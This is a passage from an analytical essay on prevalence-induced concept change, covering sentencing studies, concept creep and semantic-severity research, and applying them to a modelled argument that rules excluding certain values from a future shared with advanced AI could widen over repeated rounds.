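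Wilson's model allows for either result, because it assumes that people judge items in contrast to recent ones but also tend to repeat their recent answers. Someone who has just given murder a very high rating might therefore rate a theft higher than they otherwise would. So the effect of a single preceding case is a poor guide to the effect of a long run of mild cases.

People also compare a case with others they already have in mind. In an experiment by Rachlinski and Jourden that Leibovitch describes, people who judged only an outrageous fraud gave the offender 12.27 years on average, and people who judged only a mild armed robbery gave 6.83. When people judged both, the fraud got 10.39 years and the robbery 7.63. The sentences moved closer together, whereas simple contrast would have pushed them further apart. Perhaps people who saw only the fraud compared it with other frauds, while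 those who saw both were reminded that robbery is usually a graver crime.

People can also judge how serious an act is by comparing it with what they believe others do. In the first study in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people believed on average that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. How serious they considered their own downloading depended on where they thought it ranked among other people's, not on the amount. If beliefs about what is common matter this much, a fall in serious crime might not affect people's standards until they notice it, which may take years for someone who reads about a murder every morning.

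### Judges with lighter and heavier caseloads

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Relative Judgments* (2016), in which Leibovitch studied whether judges punish an offence more harshly when their other cases are mild. She couldn't simply compare judges in different courts, because they may also differ in their colleagues, their communities and the reasons they got the job.

Leibovitch used the random assignment of cases in Pennsylvania's Courts of Common Pleas. Judges in the same district get a similar mix of cases in the long run, but a newly elected judge may happen to start with unusually mild or serious ones. The state gives each offence a gravity score from 1 to 14, so she could measure how serious each judge's early cases were.

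Leibovitch paired new judges who had begun hearing criminal cases in the same district and the same year, but one of whom had started with less serious cases. After about three months, on average, their caseloads had become similar, and she compared their sentences from then on. In her later summary, she reports that the judges with the milder start gave sentences two months longer on average, a difference of 25% given an average sentence of eight months. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to give a sentence in or above the "aggravated" range of the state's guidelines. The difference took about six months to disappear.

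The early cases are the most likely explanation for this. The two groups of judges were similar in sex, party affiliation and earlier legal careers. Their later cases were similar in gravity, the defendants' criminal records and how often they went to trial. Habit or anchoring would have produced the opposite result, since a judge used to giving short sentences for minor crimes would have been more lenient in later cases.

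The study still doesn't directly test whether standards shift as serious cases become rarer, because Leibovitch compared judges who started with different caseloads and did not follow judges as their caseloads went from serious to mild. All of them were new to the bench, and a judge with 20 years' experience might shift less. She also measured punishment rather than what judges include in a category. A judge who gives a burglar ten months instead of eight hasn't started to count new conduct as burglary, which the law wouldn't allow. The result for the aggravated range is a little closer to our question, because there the judge chooses a more severe class of sentence for the same offence.

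The six months are informative because the laboratory experiments lasted a single session. A judge who compared each case with only the last ten or so would probably have stopped showing the effect within a few weeks. These judges seem to have drawn on cases from a longer period, but their first cases did not set their standards permanently. If judges compare each case with those from roughly the past few months, a judge who sees only mild cases should stay harsh for as long as the cases remain mild. Leibovitch suggests that the effect may persist where caseloads differ permanently, though her natural experiment couldn't test this.

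Judges can also shift the other way, becoming harsher after a serious case. Srinivasan studied 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave between 2011 and 2022. He compared judges who had just sentenced a first-degree murderer with others in the same courthouse who had not. In the ten days after the murder sentence, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer, an increase of about 13% of the average sentence. The increase was larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer and for those facing more serious charges.

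Srinivasan thinks the result is consistent with anchoring, though he can't rule out some other explanations. First-degree murder carries 20 to 60 years in prison, or life in some cases, and a number that large may influence a judge for days. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, report studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, in which misleading numbers affected hypothetical awards and sentences. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to set them in months instead of years. The length of a sentence is therefore an imperfect measure of how serious a judge thinks a crime is.

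Both court findings may be right, since Srinivasan measured the effect of one extreme case over a few days and Leibovitch measured the effect of several months of cases. But they imply opposite changes in a world without murder. Srinivasan's results imply that judges would be slightly more lenient, because no murder sentence would pull the others upwards. He estimates that the bias affects 6% of defendants at any time, so the 97-day increase averages about six days per defendant, or less than 1% of the average sentence. Leibovitch's effect was much larger and would make sentences harsher.

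### Courts, prosecutors and police

Leibovitch also points to courts whose caseloads differ permanently. In January 2010 Illinois began letting prosecutors charge repeat domestic batterers with a felony instead of a misdemeanour. The felony cases went to Chicago's criminal court, whose judges also heard much graver crimes, while the misdemeanours stayed with a specialised domestic-violence division. Offenders in the criminal court then got shorter sentences than the specialised division would have given them if the same offence had been charged as a misdemeanour, although the legislature had meant to increase punishment. About a year later, officials moved the felony cases to the specialised division.

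The story fits her theory, but she learned of the sentencing gap from conversations with judges, lawyers and court staff, and reports no sentencing data for it. Judges who hear only domestic violence cases may also understand domestic violence better or care about it more.

Similar doubts apply to the finding that rural and suburban courts tend to sentence more harshly than courts in big cities. Rural judges see fewer serious crimes, but they also work in different communities. *When in Rome... on local norms and sentencing decisions* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) studied North Carolina, where judges rotate between courts. Judges who arrived in a new court gradually adopted its sentencing norms, and the preferences of local constituents predicted those norms. So if our magistrate becomes harsher after her transfer to a quiet district, the cause may be the milder cases or the district's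 sentencing norms.

In interviews that Leibovitch cites, some prosecutors describe becoming softer over time, especially as they moved on to more serious felonies. Some circumstances that outrage junior prosecutors seem routine to experienced ones, who also offer more lenient plea bargains. Police officers in high-crime areas likewise tolerate drug offences and prostitution that officers elsewhere pursue.

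In these examples the threshold rises as serious cases become common, as it did in the study where the share of blue dots increased. But prosecutors also learn from experience which cases are worth fighting. An officer with three shootings to investigate has to leave minor offences alone, however serious she thinks they are.

### Bullying and other concepts over the decades

The court studies cover months or careers, whereas Haslam's claim about concept creep covers roughly half a century. He based his 2016 article on histories of individual concepts, including bullying. The concept of bullying spread beyond the playground and came to cover milder acts. Haslam and colleagues recount that people also stopped requiring the bully to be more powerful than the victim, and began to count shunning as well as intimidation.

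This history is good evidence that the definition widened, but it doesn't show whether a teacher in 1975 would have judged a particular playground incident differently from a teacher today, or why researchers changed the definition. They may have changed it because they discovered that shunning hurts children as much as shoving does, and not merely because serious cases had become rarer.

Haslam's example of racism is closer to prevalence-induced concept change. As violent bigotry declined, concepts of racism began to include subtler forms, which psychologists call "modern", "aversive" and "implicit" prejudice. We would expect this order of events if people widened the category because clear cases had become rare, but also if bigots had learned to hide their views and psychologists had found ways to detect them.

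Other researchers have looked for concept creep in large collections of text. In about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became relatively more frequent. Some of the concepts also broadened. Writers came to associate "addiction", for example, less with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. Haslam and colleagues describe similar but somewhat less striking changes for trauma and addiction in a general collection of American texts. Much of this is horizontal creep, in which a concept spreads to new kinds of cases, such as from heroin to video games. We can't infer from it whether writers now call milder drug habits addictions.

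Researchers look for vertical creep by estimating a word's *semantic severity*, or how negative and emotionally intense its context is. They calculate this from people's ratings of the five words before and after each appearance of the word. If writers apply "trauma" to milder experiences, the surrounding words should become milder too. One team found this change in 871,340 psychology abstracts since the 1970s.

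By contrast, Xiao and colleagues found that the severity of "anxiety" and "depression" rose in both academic and general texts. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* tested this again in the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "depression" rose by about 0.004 points a year, or about 0.2 points over the whole period, from an average of about 7.8. The severity of "anxiety" and "trauma" did not change significantly.

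The severity of "depression" rose because writers had begun to use the word more often in discussions of mental health, where the surrounding words are graver. Once the researchers accounted for this context, the year of publication no longer had a significant effect. A word's severity can therefore rise without people changing how serious they consider a particular condition.

In the same study, the severity of names for specific disorders, such as schizophrenia, fell when the researchers analysed them together, which seems to give some support for vertical creep. But of the 19 specific terms common enough to analyse separately, 18 showed no change and one rose in severity, so the overall decline may come from a change in which disorders the newspaper wrote about. General terms such as "mental illness" showed no trend.

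I don't think a rise in semantic severity is strong evidence against a lower threshold. A campaigner who wants people to count a single cruel message as bullying has good reason to describe its effects in grave language. If many people wrote this way, "bullying" would cover milder acts while the words around it became more severe.

### Judging the same cases by two standards

Studies of psychiatric diagnosis avoid this problem because researchers can apply two standards to the same patients. The DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, was revised several times between its third edition in 1980 and its fifth in 2013. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies in which the same people received diagnoses under successive editions. It found that later editions did not generally classify more people as ill. Some disorders did expand, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity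 disorder, and some eating and substance use disorders.

This is the clearest evidence against a general fall in the threshold for mental disorder, at least in the official criteria. But committees revise the DSM after long deliberation. Two psychiatrists using the same criteria can still disagree about how much distress counts as "significant", and the meta-analysis was not designed to show whether psychiatrists would have set that threshold in the same place in 2013 as in 1980.

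Researchers could use short stories to test ordinary people's thresholds in much the same way. For *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) wrote 66 stories and kept 40 for their scale, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a woman in a shopping mall clutches her purse, without realising it, as two African American men walk towards her. People rate from 1 to 6 how far they agree that this is an example of prejudice. Someone has broader concepts if they accept more of the stories.

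So far, psychologists have used the scale to compare people with one another, not to track change over decades. McGrath and Haslam predicted that older people would have narrower concepts because they had learned the words when the words covered less. However, Haslam and colleagues report that age was unrelated to breadth. Perhaps ordinary people's concepts haven't widened much, or perhaps older people's concepts have widened along with everyone else's. The second possibility would fit prevalence-induced concept change, since old and young now live among the same mix of cases, but it would fit equally well if people pick up the way others currently use a word.

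### Do broader concepts seem less serious?

If a category grows to include milder cases, people may take it less seriously. Suppose we score the severe, moderate and mild incidents at the school 3, 2 and 1. The incidents that staff recorded as bullying average 2.25 in the first year and 1.35 ten years later, after staff have begun to count mild incidents. Parents who hear that a child has been bullying others might reasonably imagine something less alarming than before, and might want a lighter punishment.

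But the average would have fallen to 2.03 even if staff had kept the old threshold, because severe incidents had become rare. The finding about "trauma" has the same problem. If psychologists now write about less severe traumas, semantic severity alone can't show whether they have widened the concept or have fewer severe traumas to write about.

There is also evidence that people with broader concepts punish mild cases more. In a study described by Haslam and colleagues, people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that the woman in a case of workplace sexism had suffered harm and deserved compensation, and that the man deserved punishment. These people may have cared more about sexism to begin with, so we can't conclude that broadening a concept makes anyone harsher. Still, the result is consistent with Leibovitch's finding that judges gave longer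 sentences for similar crimes after a run of mild cases.

Both effects could occur together. When staff start to count a mild insult as bullying, a child who would have gone unpunished is now punished, while the average punishment for bullying falls. Widening the category would then leave people just below the old threshold worse off, even if everyone took the label less seriously. Lighter penalties might soften the effect of a wider exclusion rule, but not if the rule either grants a group its share of resources or denies it everything.

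### Rates of harm and the breadth of concepts

To connect these changes to prevalence, we would have to compare the breadth of each concept with how common the harm itself was. The studies of text described above track words over time without comparing them with rates of assault, bullying or abuse. Haslam and colleagues mention the decline of violence only as a possible contributor to concept creep. Without that comparison, the link between falling prevalence and the historical widening of these concepts is a conjecture.

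The timing also fits better with a growing concern about harm than with a shortage of serious cases. In Google's collection of digitised books, moral language about harm rose steeply from around 1980. If Moynihan was right that crime and disorder were increasing in America in the 1970s and 1980s, people there may have begun to write more about harm before it declined. This evidence is not decisive, because how often a word is used doesn't show how broadly it is applied, and violence may already have been falling in other countries or in forms that Moynihan didn't discuss.

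Even a close match between the decline of a harm and the widening of its concept would be weak evidence that one caused the other. Over the same decades, people became richer, stayed longer in education and went online, and any of these changes could track the widening just as well. A better study would compare places where the same harm fell at different times. Researchers could ask people in each place to judge the same short stories every few years, and measure the harm with anonymous surveys of victims instead of police records. If falling prevalence widens concepts, people should begin to count milder stories as examples of the harm soon after it falls in their own area, while people in places where it has not yet fallen should not.

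## How could ending atrocities widen the rules on excluded values?

Advanced AI has not yet rid any society of atrocities, so the claim that such a society would exclude more and more values rests on an argument. We can check the argument's steps only against evidence from much smaller settings.

### Proposals for sharing the future

Forethought sees great potential for moral trade in a technologically advanced society. Groups would still differ in which resources they want, how soon they want them and how much risk they will accept. A group attached to our own solar system could keep it and give up distant galaxies to a group that doesn't care where its resources are. Some groups could share resources. Hedonists, who value only bliss, and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Advanced AI could search for such bargains and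 make the contracts very hard to break.

Groups that want as much as possible of one particular thing gain less from trade. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both prize worship but serve different gods. They agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so each probably has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with the other.

*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes another disagreement that people might settle by trade. Some think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while others think it must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. The first group might find a future run by AI empty even if nothing in it offended them morally. They would then have a reason to want less of it, but not to exclude it as harmful.

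Forethought and Ord both say less about excluding the worst values than about sharing with the rest. Ord suggests that people who find a practice terrible could offer those who engage in it something in return for stopping, much as Victoria could pay meat-eaters to become vegetarians. He thinks any harm these trades do by outsiders' standards is unlikely to outweigh their benefits if people of all views take part. When he discusses such trades, he proposes no rule for denying anyone a share.

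Forethought is more worried, mainly that groups will extract resources from others by threatening to do things those others abhor. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, even if it took only a small fraction of people's resources. Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

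Neither Ord's article nor Forethought discusses prevalence-induced concept change, which Levari and colleagues named three years after Ord's article appeared. Forethought discusses several things that could prevent a good outcome, including concentrated power and majority bans, but not a gradual change in what the majority considers harmful. A remark in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* comes closer, raising the possibility that people who lived in a near-best future would decide it could be much better, as on a hedonic treadmill, where people get used to what they have. But the remark concerns how good a future seems, not which conduct people would forbid.

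Levari and colleagues come close to this argument, starting from concept change rather than from proposals for sharing the future. They warn that well-meaning people may fail to notice their own success because they judge each new case in "the decreasingly problematic context that they themselves have brought about". They had present-day institutions in mind, such as those that try to reduce unethical research. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines their warning with those proposals.

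### The argument in five premises

1. Advanced AI makes massacre, torture and other atrocities rare.
2. The people who apply the exclusion rule then see mostly milder cases.
3. Their threshold falls, over years as it did over minutes in the laboratory.
4. They write the lower threshold into the rule.
5. The authorities suppress whatever the rule newly bars, so the remaining cases are milder still, and the process repeats.

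If all five premises are true, the rule will eventually deny a share to values whose harms its founders would have considered minor. Without the last premise, the rule widens once and stops. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 17% chance.

There is no direct evidence on whether AI will make atrocities rare. An AI system powerful enough to prevent massacres might also help whoever controls it to commit them. Whether atrocities become rare also depends on what counts as one. Forethought notes that factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. It also expects that people will be able to design digital minds that never complain and that enjoy their servitude. Someone who considers either practice an atrocity may think that atrocities will become more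 common. So the argument applies only to a society that has stopped most of what *it* regards as atrocious.

### Rare acts and rare values

The AI in the first premise suppresses acts, whereas an exclusion rule denies a share to certain values. Acts can become rare while the values behind them stay common, so the argument may fail at an early step.

Suppose a thousand groups apply for a share of the future, and 50 of them want to torture people. If AI prevents all torture, those 50 groups will still want to do it and can still apply. Clear cases will make up 5% of the applications the judges read, as before, so we have no reason to expect the judges' threshold to move.

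One reply is that values may fade when people can no longer act on them. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that Mormons should prohibit polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If cruel values faded the same way, applications from people who hold them would become rare too.

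Groups that want victims might also hide it, since admitting it would mean getting nothing. The judges would then see few openly cruel applications, even if many applicants were cruel. Their threshold for exclusion could fall, so that they rejected groups with milder values while the most dangerous groups got through.

The exclusion rule alone could also make cruel values rare among the applications. If the judges permanently reject the 50 groups, they will see only the other 950 at the next review, whether or not AI has prevented any torture. This version of the argument doesn't need the first premise, but it does require the judges to review applications more than once.

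New cruel values might keep appearing. Forethought expects people's values to diverge as they reflect for longer, take advice from different AI systems and alter their own minds. Some people could end up wanting terrible things. But prevalence is the share of cases that are cruel, and that share could stay small. If reflection produced a thousand strange but mild ways of life for every cruel one, the judges would still see mostly mild cases.

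The argument is therefore stronger for officials who judge conduct, such as inspectors who visit settlements to see how people live, than for officials who judge declared values. Even among those who judge conduct, it is weaker for a court that hears only the gravest accusations, because the court will keep seeing grave cases after they have become rare.

### From minutes to years

The laboratory sessions lasted about an hour, but the argument holds only if the threshold for harm falls and stays low for years. The best evidence about longer periods comes from the Pennsylvania courts, where new judges who had started with mild cases gave harsher sentences for about six months. But that study measured punishment, and nobody has followed judges whose caseloads stayed mild for decades.

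*How one block of trials influences the next*, the large study of skin lesions, found that the mix of images in one block affected decisions in the next, but in the opposite direction to the one the argument needs. Over six days, 803 people judged whether images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80 images. After a block with few melanomas and feedback on every answer, people were stricter in the next block about what they called a melanoma, which is the low-prevalence effect. They were also stricter when more than two hours had passed between the blocks.

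Blocks without feedback, where we would expect people to widen the category, had no measurable effect on the next block, apart from one result that may be due to chance. But people had hardly widened the category. They were only very slightly more willing to say "melanoma" when melanomas were rare, and the difference was not significant (p = .47). With so little to carry over, this is weak evidence that a real shift would fade.

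The result may also depend on who applies the rule. Older adults in Montreal widened their concept of "blue" substantially but seemed steadier when judging research proposals, so Ammalainen and Eppinger's description of older adults as "not susceptible" to the effect is too strong. Rarity might also make the people applying the rule overlook real cruelty. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* points out that low prevalence can bias people in two opposite directions.

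The judges might be AI systems rather than humans. Forethought imagines enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates working out agreements on people's behalf, and a society might also let AI systems decide which values to admit. We can infer little from experiments on students about how such systems would behave. The small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained did not widen the rarer category, but a system that learned from human verdicts might widen it if those verdicts had already drifted.

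### From verdicts to the written rule

When people start to count milder acts as harmful, the law does not automatically change to match. Over the last 50 years, researchers widened the definition of bullying, but successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders did not generally classify more people as ill. We don't know whether a decline in clear cases contributed to either outcome. No experiment has asked people to draft a rule after clear cases have become rare, so the premise that they would write a wider one is untested.

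The people who divide up the future might also apply the exclusion rule only once. If they agreed on a treaty that named the excluded values and divided the galaxies among everyone else, later generations could develop very strict ideas about cruelty without taking away anyone's galaxies. Forethought thinks it possible that people will make the most important decisions early and that these decisions will persist. If so, people who remember real atrocities might set the threshold for exclusion before it fell.

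The people who draft a treaty can't foresee every case. Suppose a treaty bars slavery, and a group then creates digital servants who never complain and who enjoy their work. A judge has to decide whether they are slaves. If she has seen only mild cases, her threshold for calling something slavery may already have fallen, and later judges may treat her decision as a precedent. A long series of such decisions could widen the ban without any change to the treaty's text. How fast this happened would depend on how often new cases arose and whether judges could take back a share that a group had already received.

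### No experiment has run a second round

The most ambitious premise is that the process repeats. But Levari and colleagues changed the prevalence of clear cases only once in each session, and participants' answers did not affect what they saw next, so a student who started calling purplish dots blue did not make purplish dots rarer.

Albrecht and Spektor came a little closer to imitating repeated suppression in their tests of neural networks. In one series, the upper category was common for 250 items, rare for 250, common again for 250 and then rare again. But the second drop only repeated the first. They would have had to remove the milder items too.

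In the skin-lesion study, some people twice completed a block with few melanomas and no feedback, at least a day apart. The second block produced no reliable further shift. But melanomas were equally common in both blocks, so their prevalence had not declined further.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could estimate where a participant draws the line between purple and blue, remove every shade she usually calls blue, and show her dots in the remaining shades for a few hundred trials. They could then estimate the line again and repeat the procedure. If the line stopped moving after two or three rounds, the argument would support at most a limited widening. If it kept moving towards purple, that would be some evidence that the process can sustain itself, at least for colours.

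### An illustration of repeated suppression

Until someone does this, we can only work out what would happen if range-frequency theory were true and applied to harm. The numbers below are invented. As in the earlier illustration, severity runs from 0 to 10, judges count a case as harmful if its score reaches 0.5, and w is the weight they give to range rather than rank.

Suppose the authorities have suppressed everything above the last threshold, T, and the remaining cases are spread evenly below it. The judges still regard 10 as the worst possible severity. The next threshold is then

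0.5 / (w/10 + (1 − w)/T)

The table starts from cases spread over the whole scale. In the last column, the judges have forgotten the old extremes, so the worst conduct they can imagine is the worst that still occurs.

| Round | Threshold, w = 0.5 | Threshold, w = 0.8 | Threshold, old extremes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.91 | 1.25 |
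| 4 | 2.00 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.77 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.75 | 0.01 |

With equal weights, the threshold after n rounds is 10/(n + 1), so it falls by less each round but never stops falling. If w is above 0.5, the threshold levels off at 10 − 5/w, which is 3.75 when w = 0.8. Otherwise, it keeps falling towards zero. If the judges forget the old extremes, position and rank become the same number, so the threshold halves every round whatever the weights are.

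Judges who gave range and rank equal weight would bar four-fifths of the original scale by the fourth round, but they could easily think they were becoming more tolerant. They would condemn a smaller share of the cases they saw each time: 50% in the first round, 33% in the second, 25% in the third and 20% in the fourth.

The model doesn't specify how long a round takes. Each round must last long enough for the judges to get used to milder cases, for the rule to change and for the authorities to suppress what it newly bars. If that takes a generation, ten rounds would take two or three centuries, which is short compared with the time it would take to settle other galaxies.

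The result also depends heavily on the assumption that suppressed conduct disappears. People might instead do the worst thing the rule still allows. Suppose everyone who had been above 5 moves to between 4.5 and 5 after the first round. With equal weights, the next threshold is about 4.6, not 3.33, because conduct below 4.5 keeps its old rank. So the process would be much slower if offenders moderated their conduct than if they gave it up.

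### Would the memory of atrocities stop the process?

People who live in peace can still read history, visit memorials and watch violent films. These could keep their range of known harms wide, which is why the judges in the first two columns of the table still treat 10 as the worst possible severity. But if rank matters as much as range, as in the first column, the threshold keeps falling even though everyone remembers the worst harms.

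Memory would help more if the judges also ranked new cases against old atrocities. If they give range and rank equal weight, and a fifth of the cases they have in mind come from records spread evenly over the whole scale, the threshold stops falling at about 1.7. If three-fifths of the cases come from the records, it stops at 3.75, as it does with w = 0.8.

Some evidence suggests that people do use such material. The 2023 study mentioned earlier found that reading descriptions of traumatic events narrowed people's concept of trauma. Levari's finding that more extreme cases reduced or removed the effect suggests that the range of cases people see matters a good deal. But the Harvard students who judged research proposals had presumably heard of much worse abuses than an experiment with frozen faeces, and they still became stricter about ambiguous proposals. Knowing about atrocities may not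 help much if nothing reminds people of them while they judge a case.

### Would the rule reach harmless conduct?

A sceptic could point out that the laboratory effect appeared mainly in borderline cases. If an exclusion rule shifted in a similar way, it would come to exclude some disputed practices but not ordinary ways of life.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a single shift to bar plainly mild conduct, but it is less decisive if the process repeats, because each round changes which cases are borderline. In the illustration, with range and rank weighted equally, conduct with a severity of 3 scores 0.30 at first, so nobody thinks of barring it. Once everything above 5 has gone, its score rises to 0.45, which makes it borderline. Once everything above 3.33 has gone, its score is 0.60, and the rule bars it. No experiment has followed a case along this path, so this answer to the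 sceptic depends entirely on the untested premise that the process repeats.

In the model, conduct with a severity of exactly zero always scores zero and is never barred. This protects few ways of life, because few are harmless in everyone's eyes. Some people may see a little harm in raising children in a strict religion, keeping pets, or taking dangerous drugs for pleasure. Even if the judges were right that a practice does some harm, they would be excluding it for harm that the people who wrote the rule would have let pass.

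### Permanent exclusion

When an ethics board becomes too strict, researchers can appeal, revise their proposals or try again next year. The board may also relax if appalling proposals become more common, just as participants in the 2018 dot study narrowed their idea of blue when blue dots became more common. An exclusion rule may be impossible to correct, because other groups may have settled the excluded group's galaxies by the time the judges reconsider. AI-enforced contracts, which would let strangers trust each other, could also prevent anyone from undoing the division of galaxies.

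An excluded group could lose a lot even when everyone else gains little. Forethought argues that some moral views are easy to satisfy, so a tiny share of all resources would be enough for a near-best future by their standards. In the earlier scenario, people with ordinary moral views build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians. If the judges excluded the first group over some mild practice, it would lose everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would gain one more galaxy among a vast number.

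Some groups would still welcome the extra resources. If ten groups have equal shares and the judges exclude five, each remaining group's share doubles. A group that always wants more therefore has a reason to describe its rivals' conduct as harmful, whether or not it believes this. Participants in the 2018 experiments had no such incentive, because they gained nothing by calling a dot blue or rejecting a proposal.

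A ban can also give people what they would otherwise have to trade for. Ord explains that each party compares a proposed trade with the *default*, which is what would happen without one. People who object to a legal practice have to offer something to stop it. If the exclusion rule bars the practice, they get the same result without offering anything, and the people who valued it can no longer offer to give it up in exchange for something else. So as the rule widens, fewer practices are left to trade over.

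Forethought lists the concentration of power among the main obstacles to a good outcome from trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include people with the correct moral view. Another danger is that if a few people control the AI that enforces the rule, they may also control which cases reach the judges and who receives the confiscated resources. They could show the judges a misleadingly mild set of cases, or order them to be stricter.

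A majority could widen the rule in stages even if nobody's perception of harm changed. Suppose groups are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the severity of their conduct, and each votes to exclude any group that behaves worse than itself. The median group is at 5, so a majority can exclude everyone above 5. The median of those who remain is 2.5, so the next vote excludes everyone above that, and the threshold halves each time. Groups that foresaw this would have reason to vote against the first exclusion. But a group at 3 might see no danger, because everyone would still regard its conduct as mild during the first vote.

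## Would wider exclusion be a mistake, and could a rule be made to resist it?

Levari and colleagues accept that a shopper should widen the concept of "ripe" when yellow bananas are scarce, but think a police officer should not widen the concept of "assault" when violent crime is rare. Similarly, a referee should not award a field goal for a near miss because nobody has scored. People need to know in advance what counts as assault, and they can't if the definition depends on what everyone else has been doing.

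An exclusion rule seems closer to "assault", whose meaning should stay fixed, than to "ripe", which a shopper can reasonably apply more loosely when ripe fruit is scarce. Groups would plan their lives and make bargains on the understanding that only certain conduct could make them lose their share. Other decisions about harm are more like the shopper's. A charity that has helped to cure the worst diseases should turn to milder ones, and it would be odd to accuse it of lowering its standards.

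Levari and colleagues "take no position" on whether the historical expansion of concepts such as abuse and prejudice is good or bad. They can still call the shifts in their experiments mistakes, because only the mix of cases changed in the experiments. Over several decades, people may also have learned something about the harms themselves.

### Discovery or drift?

Suppose a town has a murder every week, and nobody has time to ask how the local care home treats its residents. When the murders stop, a reporter visits and finds that staff tie confused residents to their beds. The decline in murder explains why she noticed, but the treatment itself justifies her calling it harmful. People who welcome broader concepts of harm often have something like this in mind. Even Haslam (2016), who warned that concept creep could turn everyday experience into pathology, thought conceptual change was "often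 well motivated".

Philosophers have argued about such cases mostly in connection with racism. Liao and Hansen (2026), in *Conceptual Inflation*, trace much of the dispute to the sociologist Robert Miles, who complained in 1989 that other scholars had stretched the concept too far. Lawrence Blum later worried that "racist" would lose its moral force and that people of different races would find it harder to talk honestly. Elizabeth Anderson would reserve the word for the most hateful people, partly because those accused under a broad definition often can't tell what they did wrong. Tommie Shelby, by contrast, gives more weight to how a broad concept helps the people most vulnerable to racism. Michael Hardimon objects that a word confined to past wrongs would have no critical force today.

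Cabezas, in *Is Conceptual Inflation a Problem for a Theory of Institutional Racism?*, defends a broad concept in more detail. On the narrow view, an institution is racist only if its conduct stems from racial ill will or disregard. Cabezas also counts an institution as racist if it helps to maintain a system of racial oppression and racist ideology makes it seem legitimate. He argues that after openly racist laws collapsed in the United States, informal and officially colour-blind practices kept advantages just as unequal. If he is right, some of what looks like milder racism does comparable damage by other means, and people who extend the word to it haven't lowered their threshold. He could be wrong about the damage, but his argument doesn't depend on how rare open racists have become.

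Both sides can be too quick to assume that a word has widened. The adjective "racist" was applied to a court in 1942, although a common story holds that it described only individuals until the 1960s. That is the earliest clear use for an institution that Liao and Hansen found in a historical collection of American texts, and it came six years before the earliest for a person. They found 21 clear uses for individuals before 1967 and 20 for institutions. These numbers are small and don't show whether people now apply the word to milder conduct.

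The case against widening starts with the fact that a reviewer's verdict can change because of what else she has read. Suppose our reviewer approves the itching-plant study in the morning and rejects another proposal in the afternoon. If she can find no difference between them apart from what she read in between, her rejection is not evidence that the second proposal is worse. *The Power of the Normal* (Sunstein, 2018) describes such judgments as an artifact of what else people see.

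But the same objection applies to her approval in the morning. *What Is Normal* (2021) describes shifts in both directions: "opprobrium expansion", when people condemn milder acts as behaviour improves, and "opprobrium contraction", when they excuse worse acts as behaviour deteriorates. Founders of an exclusion rule who had lived through massacres might have allowed some cruel practices only because these seemed trivial by comparison. So the argument from causes undermines confidence in their threshold as well as in the later one.

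The founders' threshold has a different advantage because people relied on it. A group may have given up its claim to a nearby star in return for a promise that its way of life was safe. This reliance is a reason not to move the threshold by accident, but a weaker reason not to move it deliberately after someone has shown that the founders overlooked a serious wrong.

### Would the judge endorse her verdict beside the old cases?

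One way to separate discovery from drift is to show the judge the old cases beside the new one and ask whether she still endorses her verdict. Suppose a religious settlement punishes disobedient teenagers by locking them up alone for two days. The founders admitted a group with a similar practice, but sixty years later, a judge who has never seen anything worse excludes the settlement. An appeal body then gives her the earlier group's file and a sample of other cases the founders admitted or excluded.

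If she now wants to let the settlement keep its share, her first verdict probably depended on the mix of cases. If she stands by that verdict, the appeal body should ask her what the founders missed. She might cite later research on what solitary confinement does to adolescents, which would be much more persuasive than an answer like "it just seems worse to me than it did to them."

The appeal body has to ask for a reason because the comparison can't show who was right. Range-frequency theory predicts that anyone who sees the founders' mix of cases will move towards the founders' threshold, even if the founders were callous. So if the judge withdraws her verdict after seeing those cases, it was unstable but not necessarily wrong. If she keeps it, that is better evidence that it was right, because the old cases should have made her more lenient.

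The sample of old cases also has to include some near the threshold, because almost anything would look acceptable compared only with massacres. Sunstein (2020) argues in *Growing Outrage* that people compare outrageous behaviour with other behaviour of the same kind, so a judge assessing a form of confinement may ignore files about torture and think only about other forms of confinement. The files should also describe what happened without using words like "abuse" or "slavery". Sunstein argues that once people place an act in an unacceptable category, it can take on the category's stigma even if it is mild or harmless.

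The wording of the question may also affect her answer. *Reluctance to Downplay* concerns people's unwillingness to treat one serious wrong as less bad than another. It describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of crimes side by side, such as the kidnapping of two children and the kidnapping of four. The researchers asked some participants whether one crime was more wrong, and others whether one was less wrong. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the researchers expected more people to condemn both crimes equally when the question used "less", because calling a crime less wrong can sound like excusing it. If they were right, the appeal body should ask the judge which case is worse rather than which is milder.

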